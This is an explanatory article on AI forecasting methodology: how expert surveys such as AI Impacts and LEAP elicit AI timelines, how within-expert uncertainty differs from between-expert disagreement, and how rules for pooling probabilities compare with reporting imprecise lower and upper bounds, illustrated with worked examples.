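# Representing expert disagreement in AI forecasts: single probabilities or probability ranges

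## How experts forecast AI timelines, and how far they disagree

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some stated ability, and how likely it is to do serious harm. Governments, companies and researchers want such estimates because they need to know how long they have to prepare. Past frequencies are little help because these events have never happened, so many estimates come from asking experts, who give very different answers. Anyone using those answers has to choose whether to merge them into one probability, report a lower and an upper bound, or list them side by side. A minister who hears "40%" may act quite differently from one who hears "between 10% and 80%", even though both figures can come from the same three experts.

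A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. A single year, such as 2040, is not enough, because it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks it is that AI will get there by 2032. The full forecast is usually drawn as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. It is written F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date. The curve never falls, and it levels off at the probability that the event ever happens, which may be well below 100%.

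### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

An interviewer can get such a curve from an expert in two ways. In the fixed-years format, the interviewer names a year and the expert gives a probability ("How likely is it by 2035?"). In the fixed-probabilities format, the interviewer names a probability and the expert gives a year ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). An expert with a settled CDF in mind would give matching answers, since both questions pick out points on the same curve. For example, an expert who puts the chance by 2035 at 30% would also name 2035 as the year when the chance reaches 30%.

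The research group AI Impacts used both formats in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In either format, a respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a smooth distribution to the three points and combines the fitted curves into an aggregate CDF, a procedure that AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* covers in detail. Much of any published curve therefore depends on the analyst's choices, because the answers constrain each fitted curve at only three points. Its shape between those points, and especially in the far tail, depends on the family of curves the analyst chose.

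Survey respondents often don't have a settled probability curve in mind when they answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports significant framing effects in expert surveys on AI, meaning that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

### One distribution or a set of them

A forecaster who commits to a single curve has a precise prior, which is one probability distribution that assigns an exact number to every event before new evidence arrives. An imprecise probability instead represents belief by a set or range of probabilities, which come from a set of distributions called the credal set. For any event, the lower probability is the smallest that any distribution in the credal set assigns, and the upper probability is the largest. A precise prior is the special case in which the credal set has only one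 member, so the lower and upper probabilities are equal.

An invented panel makes this concrete, and it will come back throughout. Call it Panel A. Three forecasters answer the same question about the same event, and they put its probability by 2035 at 10%, 30% and 80%. If all three opinions go into the credal set, the lower probability of the event is 10% and the upper is 80%. The probabilities that it will not happen by 2035 are 90%, 70% and 20%, so the lower probability of "not by 2035" is 20% and the upper is 90%. The two pairs are tied together by a rule that holds in general:

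lower probability of an event = 1 − upper probability of its opposite

For Panel A, that is 10% = 1 − 90%. The bounds don't show which values between them are more plausible, so "10% to 80%" is not a confidence interval. A single person with little evidence might also hold a credal set with these bounds, declining to give a number more exact than "between 10% and 80%".

### What the current surveys found

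AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

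The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The time from the survey to that date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The latest responses date from the end of 2024 and were more than 18 months old when published. The survey team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team drew its list.

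AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. The gap suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers, and the wider breakdown in Portfolio supports this. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Either 10% or 18% would be a fair summary of the researchers' answers, so when a group is this divided, a single figure depends on which average is reported.

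The other large current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, with superforecasters (people who have scored very well in forecasting tournaments) as a comparison group. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the definition there is long. AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

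- It can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards of performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people perform.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Even then, LEAP asked about future agreement among its panelists rather than when such a system will exist. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that the system exists, and then the year in which they expected this, if it happens. This combines the two formats, with a probability for a fixed year followed by years for fixed probabilities. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year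 of 2047.

The condition is easy to lose, and the post's own heading shortens the result to a median forecast of 2050. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives a rough unconditional curve: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100. On a straight line between those points, the even-odds year is about 2057. (The sum is only approximate, because the median answers to different questions need not belong to any one expert.)

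The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 describe how unsure the typical expert is, not how much the panelists disagree with each other. The published figures would be the same even if every panelist had given exactly those three years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier LEAP report, shows how far experts disagree on several questions. It analyses the first three waves, which ran in 2025 with a panel of 339 experts. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. On medicine, the top quarter estimated that most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Profession does not seem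 to explain much of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on the whole, so most of the disagreement must be within professions.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Two different things can make a group's forecast wide. Within-expert uncertainty is the spread of one expert's own distribution. Between-expert disagreement is the spread of forecasts across experts. A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, separates them:

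total variance = average within-expert variance + variance of the experts' means

For n equally weighted experts, where expert i has mean date μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, this is

Var(T) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The "total" here is for the linear pool, a combined forecast made by picking an expert at random and then drawing a date from that expert's distribution. The next section discusses the linear pool.

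Panel B, the second invented panel, illustrates the formula. Two forecasters each give a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the date of some AI capability. One has a mean of 2030 and the other a mean of 2050, and both have a standard deviation of 2 years. Each variance is 2² = 4, so the average within-expert variance is 4. The means each lie 10 years from their average of 2040, so their variance is 10² = 100. The total variance is 4 + 100 = 104, about 96% of which comes from disagreement. The combined standard deviation is about 10.2 years, roughly five times that of either forecaster. Both forecasters are confident, though. The first puts about 95% of the probability between 2026 and 2034, the second puts about 95% between 2046 and 2054, and neither thinks 2040 is at all likely.

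The identity also works for yes-or-no events. A forecast that gives an event probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). For Panel A, the three variances are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.16, which average about 0.153. The variance of the three probabilities around their mean of 40% is about 0.087. These two parts add up to 0.24, the variance of a single 40% forecast (0.4 × 0.6), and disagreement accounts for about 36% of it. Someone who sees only the 40% can calculate the total variance but not how much of it comes from disagreement.

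Real experts fall somewhere between the two panels. Across all the questions in the first three LEAP waves on which panelists could express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that within-forecaster uncertainty explained 49% of the total variation and between-forecaster disagreement 51%. Panel B would have a similar split if each forecaster had a standard deviation of 10 years, since the within-forecaster and between-forecaster variances would then both be 100. The LEAP figure is an average over many questions, so the split on any single question could be far from even. It also predates the AGI question of 2026. Panelists gave only a few percentiles each, so the team had to make assumptions about the rest of every distribution to calculate the total.

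A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no mean date or variance, because one of the possible dates is infinite. An analyst can apply the formula to a timeline only after cutting it off at some year, or after conditioning on the event happening, as LEAP did with its 2100 limit. Both steps set aside disagreement about whether the event will happen at all.

### Disagreement that no formula can repair

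All of this assumes that the experts are forecasting the same event. Often they are not, and no rule for combining their numbers will fix a problem with the questions.

The clearest case comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, when every occupation is fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecasts, which give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. These dates are inconsistent if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should then be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its 50% date should be no later.

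The same thing happened in the survey before and the survey after:

| Survey taken in | Every task (HLMI), 50% year | Every occupation, 50% year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed, but 56 years is still more than three times the 18-year wait for HLMI itself. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large and suggests that differences in definition and question format account for part of it. Respondents may think of things computers do when asked about "every task", and of a surgeon or a plumber when asked about "every occupation". Averaging the two sets of answers cannot resolve the discrepancy, whatever its cause. AI Impacts did publish a combined forecast for the 2023 survey, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that it becomes feasible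 to automate "all tasks or occupations". That range shows how widely the answers vary, but some of its width comes from the wording of the questions and would remain even if every researcher held the same view of AI.

Comparisons across surveys are worse. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people. On those counts HLMI is the harder target, yet its 50% year is 2042 and LEAP's is 2050. The two groups also answered about sixteen months apart and under different assumptions. The AI Impacts figures are conditional on science continuing without disruption, and LEAP's 2050 is conditional on the panel coming to agree on AGI before 2100. Without that condition, LEAP's year is about 2057. Definitions can vary even within one publication. A footnote in the Forecasting Research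 Institute's post describes the milestone as the first year a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost.

Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and 22.3% said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. The poll was small and run by a media company, so it deserves little weight as a measure of opinion. Still, a respondent who says "now" under that definition and a LEAP panelist who says "2050" under the institute's definition may not disagree about the technology.

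Wording can also change what a number measures. LEAP's 2025 report first described 23% as the average expert's probability that the world in 2030 would most resemble a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The question had actually asked panelists to predict which scenario the panel would choose in 2030. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the institute later corrected the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of *panelists* to choose the rapid scenario. That expected share of votes is not a probability of rapid progress, because an expert could be sure that 23% of colleagues will vote "rapid" and privately put the chance of rapid progress at 5%, or at 60%.

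Survey results may also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys that people who choose to work on AI may be more optimistic about it than others who know the subject. The company researchers missing from the AI Impacts sample could bias it the other way. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, far sooner than most of the LEAP panel. Nobody has a track record on AGI, so past accuracy can't show whose forecasts to trust. Panels A and B deliberately exclude these problems, so their members all understand the question in the same way and disagree only about the world.

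## The case for one pooled distribution

Anyone acting on Panel A or Panel B has to deal with conflicting forecasts. One option is to merge them into one distribution, on the grounds that the disagreement is evidence. When well-informed people disagree about when something will happen, everyone should be less sure of the date, and a wider distribution expresses that.

The philosopher Toby Ord defends this view in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. He thinks most people should hold broad timelines, with their probability spread over many years, rather than take either side in the usual debate over whether timelines are "short" or "long". His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance on either side. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take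 over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

### Why disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord's main argument is that when two peers (people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging) disagree, each is equally likely to be the one seeing things more clearly. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume instead that the experts outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they bring.

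Philosophers call this way of treating peers the equal weight view. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, illustrate it with an example from David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should give the two answers equal credence rather than settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. People pooling dates face the same choice between keeping both answers and splitting the difference.

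Some philosophers reject the equal weight view. Thomas Kelly once argued that a person who has reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep their original opinion, whatever a peer says. But nobody can yet check who reasoned correctly about AI timelines, the way one can check a restaurant bill with a calculator, so a forecaster who keeps their opinion on these grounds is relying on the reasoning in dispute. A more serious worry for Ord is whether the experts are peers at all. If one of them has made a bad mistake, giving that person equal weight makes the pooled forecast worse.

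Ord also points out that many experts hold broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure among people who expect powerful AI soon. He has published a distribution for the arrival of AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030" would probably think he meant within a year or so of that date.

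In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three, which is a linear pool, would be a reasonable view to adopt. Because the curves overlap, the mixture lacks the gap in the middle that pooling Panel B would produce. A different choice of forecasters would give a different curve.

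Wanting one distribution is different from wanting one year, and Ord firmly opposes naming a single year. Kokotajlo's distribution gives 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later terms. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore a 65% chance of being wrong.

A planner can calculate with the whole distribution. Ord did this when he considered whether it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk. Unmerged forecasts would give several answers, and he would still have to decide how much to trust each.

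### A precise number, and how easily it would move

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) similarly argues that someone whose best guess is 0.37 should still say 0.37 even if they are very unsure of it, because "roughly 0.4" and "fairly unlikely" carry less information. He recommends stating the uncertainty separately as resilience, which is how far the estimate would be likely to move with more evidence or thought. For example, the person might say "37%, but another hour's thought could change it by a factor of two".

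Forecasters should state an estimate's resilience, meaning how well it would hold up under further research, separately from its probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no amount of research will change that. Someone might also put 50% on it being before noon in a town they have never heard of, but a few seconds online would move that estimate to nearly 0% or 100%. Rounding doesn't show this difference, and it introduces errors when people multiply estimates together. For example, rounding a 12% chance of famine to 10% makes every product that includes it a sixth too low.

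Many people who say "30% to 50%" are describing something like the resilience of their estimate. They expect to end up somewhere in that range after more thought. They can still have a precise prior, and might be willing to bet at 37% today.

Panel A's average of 40% is not very resilient. A fourth forecaster at 80% would raise it to 50%, and one at 10% would lower it to 32.5%. If three hundred forecasters had split in the same proportions, one more would hardly move the average, but the disagreement would be just as wide. Resilience therefore doesn't measure disagreement, and a forecaster who follows Lewis's advice still has to report the disagreement separately.

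### Rules for pooling probabilities

The commonest rule is the linear pool. If expert i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the pooled probability for Panel A is (10% + 30% + 80%) / 3 = 40%. To see why averaging is reasonable, suppose that exactly one of the three forecasters has the right probability, and that someone gives each of them a one-in-three chance of being the one. By the law of total probability, the chance of the event is then the average of the three numbers. So anyone who can say how likely each expert is to be right already has a single probability for the event.

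The weights need not be equal. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a panel in which one expert works outside the exact field and gets half the weight of each of the others. If the Panel A forecaster who says 80% is treated the same way, the weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the pooled probability falls to 32%.

A theorem also supports the linear pool. Suppose a rule keeps any probability on which all the experts agree, and sets the pooled probability of each event using only the experts' probabilities for that event. Elkin and Pettigrew report a result from 1980 and 1981 that every such rule is a linear pool. Both conditions sound modest, so the theorem is a strong argument for linear pooling. But other rules have advantages that the linear pool lacks. Geometric pooling, for example, gives the same answer whether the group pools before or after learning a new fact.

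The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 80% becomes 4 and 10% becomes 1/9. With equal weights, the steps are

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Panel A's odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 4. Their product is 4/21, or about 0.190, and the cube root of that is about 0.575. Dividing 0.575 by 1.575 gives 36.5%.

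The geometric mean of odds takes extreme forecasts more seriously than the linear pool does. In his 2024 analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski gives the example of two pairs of experts, one saying 1% and 10% and the other saying 0.1% and 10%. The linear pool is almost the same for both pairs, at 5.5% and 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to about 1.0%. This sensitivity improves the pooled forecast if the expert who says 0.1% has good grounds for it, but makes it worse if that expert is just overconfident.

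Geometric pooling has another difficulty when there are more than two outcomes, because the result depends on how the analyst groups them. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who both give a 50% chance of no rain and disagree only about light and heavy rain. If the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the pooled chance of no rain stays at 50%. If the outcomes are heavy rain, light rain and no rain, it rises above 51%, which neither person believes. An analyst pooling timelines could face the same problem when choosing whether to divide them into years or decades.

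Any kind of average suits experts who have roughly the same evidence. If their evidence is separate, agreement between them should count for more. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. The doctor should arguably become more confident, but every average lies between 96% and 97%. Multiplying the two doctors' odds without taking a root gives a probability above 99%.

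On Panel A, multiplying the odds gives 16%, which is right if all three forecasters started at 50% and then each saw independent evidence. People who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so averaging seems the better default for them.

The median is the middle forecast, which is 30% on Panel A. If the highest forecast rose from 80% to 99%, the median would stay at 30%, while the linear pool would rise to about 46%. Using the median protects the result from one wild answer, but it also gives a well-founded extreme forecast no more effect than a mildly high one.

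### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

With whole timelines there is a further choice. An analyst can go year by year and average the experts' probabilities, which is vertical averaging on a chart of CDFs. Or the analyst can go probability by probability and average the experts' years, which is horizontal averaging, usually called quantile averaging. If Qᵢ(r) is the year in which expert i's curve reaches probability r, the pooled curve reaches r in the year

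Q(r) = (Q₁(r) + Q₂(r) + … + Qₙ(r)) / n

This rule needs full curves, so it gives no answer on Panel A, where each forecaster supplied one probability for one year.

The two methods give very different distributions for Panel B. The linear pool has one peak at 2030, another at 2050 and almost no probability in between, with a standard deviation of about 10.2 years. Quantile averaging takes the midpoint of the forecasters' 10% years, of their 50% years and so on, which produces one normal distribution centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 2 years. It puts about 95% of the probability between 2036 and 2044, a period to which each forecaster gives a chance of about 0.1%.

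Taking the geometric mean of odds year by year gives an even narrower result. At 2041, one forecaster is almost certain the event has happened and the other almost certain it hasn't, so their extreme odds nearly cancel out. The pooled probability rises from about 7% in 2039 to about 93% in 2041, which makes the pooled distribution narrower than either forecaster's.

| Rule | Panel A: chance by 2035 | Panel B: date of arrival |
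|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 40% | Peaks at 2030 and 2050, standard deviation about 10.2 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 36.5% | One peak at 2040, standard deviation about 0.7 years |
| Median | 30% | With only two experts, depends on the direction |
| Quantile averaging | Needs full curves | One peak at 2040, standard deviation 2 years |

In the median row, the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve when the number of experts is odd. This is because a majority of experts put at least 50% on arrival by 2040 exactly when a majority name a 50% year no later than 2040, and the same holds for any other year and probability. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) confirms that the two medians agree under certain conditions. With only two experts, the median is usually taken as the average of their two values, so the median of the probabilities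 is the linear pool and the median of the years is the quantile average. The difference between the two medians hardly matters in a large survey.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves the general pattern:

variance of linear pool ≥ average variance of the experts ≥ variance of quantile average

By the law of total variance, the variance of the linear pool includes the variance of the experts' means, but the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on those means. If the Panel B forecaster who says 2050 said 2150 instead, quantile averaging would move the peak to 2090 and leave the standard deviation at 2 years. This is a decisive fault for anyone who accepts Ord's argument that disagreement should make people less sure.

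Some evidence supports quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared it with averaging probabilities (the linear pool) on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both methods give the same mean, but quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution. It outperformed the linear pool whether the latter was overconfident or underconfident. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* adds that one method can be better in the tails of a distribution and the other in the centre.

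Cooke got a very different result from 49 expert panels in various fields. The experts had answered questions with known answers, so he could test each method's probabilities against the facts. Quantile averaging failed the test at the usual 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2. The two papers studied different experts and used different tests. Economists forecasting growth and inflation may also disagree less than Cooke's experts, and quantile averaging, which ignores how far apart experts are, does little harm when they are close. AI forecasters are often far apart, so Cooke's result probably applies more to them.

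Cooke does consider quantile averaging appropriate for interpolation. For example, someone with rainfall forecasts for 2030 and 2050 might reasonably average their quantiles to get a forecast for 2040. But Panel B's two forecasts are competing answers to the same question, so there is no intermediate quantity to estimate.

The linear pool can also be too wide. An expert is well calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Chrisman (2012), in *Combination of Assessed Distributions*, a post on a software company's blog, notes that the average of two well-calibrated experts is not necessarily well calibrated. The average adds the disagreement between the experts to their own uncertainty, which was already the right size. He argues that real experts are never perfectly calibrated, so the extra width helps offset their overconfidence.

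Cooke's data support that answer. Of the 530 experts in his studies, only 140 gave answers that would pass the 5% test. At least one of Panel B's forecasters must also be badly overconfident, because their central dates are ten standard deviations apart. The linear pool at least allows that it could be either of them.

### Weighting experts by their record

Giving experts equal weight amounts to admitting that we don't know which of them are better. The best-known way to improve on this is Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert answers calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. The calibration questions come from the expert's own field, and the analyst either knows the answers or will learn them during the study. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that, in the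 expert's judgment, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

The range between an expert's 5% and 95% figures should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would have three or more true values fall outside the range about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. The full calculation also uses the medians, and the resulting P-value is the expert's statistical accuracy score.

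Accuracy alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The weight comes from multiplying the two:

weight of expert i ∝ statistical accuracy of i × information of i

Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get a weight of zero. Information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by being precise. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.005 and 3. Multiplying each expert's scores gives 0.5 and 0.015, so the accurate expert gets about 97% of the weight. The analyst then forms a linear pool with these weights and scores it on the same calibration questions, alongside an equally weighted pool.

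In Cooke's 49 studies, performance weighting had the best combined score for accuracy and information in 40, equal weighting in 5 and quantile averaging in 4. That comparison is biased towards performance weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and test the result. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) also found that performance weighting gave better point forecasts, but it used the same pool of 530 experts.

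This method is hard to apply to AI timelines. A study needs about ten calibration questions, and the natural ones would ask experts to forecast, many years ahead, when AI will pass major thresholds. Most such forecasts have not resolved. An analyst could instead ask about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, but experts who forecast those well may be no better than others at forecasting AI in 2050.

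Another problem is that the P-value assumes the questions are independent, and questions about AI tend not to be. If AI progress speeds up in general, a forecaster who expected slow progress will get many answers wrong at once, so ten questions may test little more than one belief. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist at all where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This may apply to the arrival of advanced AI, which depends partly on investment and regulation. People who pool AI timelines mostly use equal weights because they have no good way to justify any others.

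### How the analyst's choices changed the 2023 survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is now out of date as a forecast, but it shows how these choices affect real data. Adamczewski examined each one for AI Impacts. Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-years format and half in the fixed-probabilities format. For HLMI, the median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years in the fixed-years group and within 20 years in the fixed-probabilities group. To combine the two groups, an analyst first has to turn every answer into a full curve.

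Earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. The fitting method minimised the squared error in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, making the odds hundreds of times higher. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result hardly changed.

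The pooling rule mattered much more, and several rules didn't work with this data. Averaging the years fails because years have no upper limit. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was 50 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 457,000 years.

The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. A forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero and the pooled probability 0%. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the pooled probability 100%. If the panel contains both, the pooled probability is undefined. On Panel A, changing the lowest forecast from 10% to 0% would lower the linear pool from 40% to about 37%, but it would lower the geometric mean of odds from 36.5% to 0%.

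Many respondents to the survey answered 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from one or the other. An analyst can avoid the problem by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the limits chosen. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the linear pool only once the limits reached about 10% and 90%. He thought that was too severe, since the survey itself had asked people for their 10% and 90% years.

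The remaining options were the mean and the median of the probabilities. In early years, most respondents gave low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean above the median. In later years, a minority who gave low probabilities pulled it below. The median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher, which makes the forecast look more certain. For the full automation of labour, many respondents gave probabilities near 0% for years around 2080 and 2100, and many others gave probabilities near 100%, so the mean would be a probability that few respondents gave.

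The best-known published curve and Adamczewski's preferred one give these dates:

| Version of the 2023 result | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only (HLMI), gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The gap in the middle is 26 years, but pooling alone doesn't explain it, because Adamczewski also changed the question and the curve fitting, though the fitting had little effect. Adding the answers about occupations makes the dates later, since the published curve for occupations alone reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. Replacing the mean with the median also makes the 20% year later, but it makes the 80% year earlier. The 80% year came out seven years earlier despite the occupation answers, so the median must have had a large effect there.

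### The judgement inside the rule

The main objection critics can raise to pooling is that the result depends on judgements about which rule and panel to use, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it came from the experts. Panel A's three opinions become 30%, 36.5% or 40% depending on the rule, so a government that had decided to act at 35% would act under two of the rules and wait under the third. If a fourth forecaster joined the panel and said 80%, the median would jump from 30% to 55% even though no one had changed their mind.

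Specialists also disagree about which rule to use. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule works for every occasion and that the choice should depend on the purpose, such as summarising opinion for a policymaker or deciding what a group should do. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median because it gives the same curve in both directions, which is convenient but has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

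Defenders reply that analysts can make the judgement visible by publishing the rule, the weights and the data, and showing how the result changes when these do. Adamczewski released his code with the survey data and settings for the main choices, so anyone who prefers the mean can rerun the analysis with it. Defenders can add that refusing to pool doesn't remove the judgement, because readers will make their own. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, which was much earlier, and one gave both. This is a small sample, but it suggests that writers who are given separate results tend to report only one.

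The reply works for readers who look at the alternatives. It helps less with the disagreement itself, because trying different rules doesn't show how far apart the experts are. On Panel A, the averages from different rules range from 30% to 40%, while the forecasters' probabilities range from 10% to 80%.

Published charts can blur the same distinction. Earlier plots of the survey included a 95% band around the average curve that measured only sampling error. With so many respondents, that band is narrow however much they disagree. Adamczewski replaced it with shading that covers the middle half of the individual forecasts. His pooled curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, and the shaded area for that year runs from 1% to 60%.

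## The case for lower and upper bounds

In AI Impacts' chart, a pooled curve runs over a shaded area from 1% to 60%, and most readers will remember the curve. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would leave out the curve and publish the range as the forecast. On Panel A, they would put the chance of the event by 2035 at between 10% and 80%, without adding that it is really about 40%. Besides wanting to show disagreement honestly, they think the evidence about AI in 2035 is too thin to favour 40% over 35% or 50%, so anyone who gives an exact number claims to know more than anybody does.

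### Evidence that doesn't settle on a number

The philosopher James Joyce makes this case with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who knows nothing about the coin could spread their belief evenly over every possible bias, from a coin that always lands tails to one that always lands heads. This precise prior gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, as for a fair coin. But it also makes every possible number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or about 16.8%, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for ranking those two events. Joyce would represent that person's belief by a set of distributions, some of which make fewer than 17 heads more likely than rolling a six and some less likely.

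Defenders of precise priors reply that a prior describes what a person believes before seeing the evidence, so it makes little sense to ask whether evidence justifies it. They argue that someone who knows nothing about the coin still has to expect something, and the even spread is one consistent way to do so. This reply is fair if the person really holds such a belief, but many people who answer questions about AI may not, since rewording a question can change their answers substantially.

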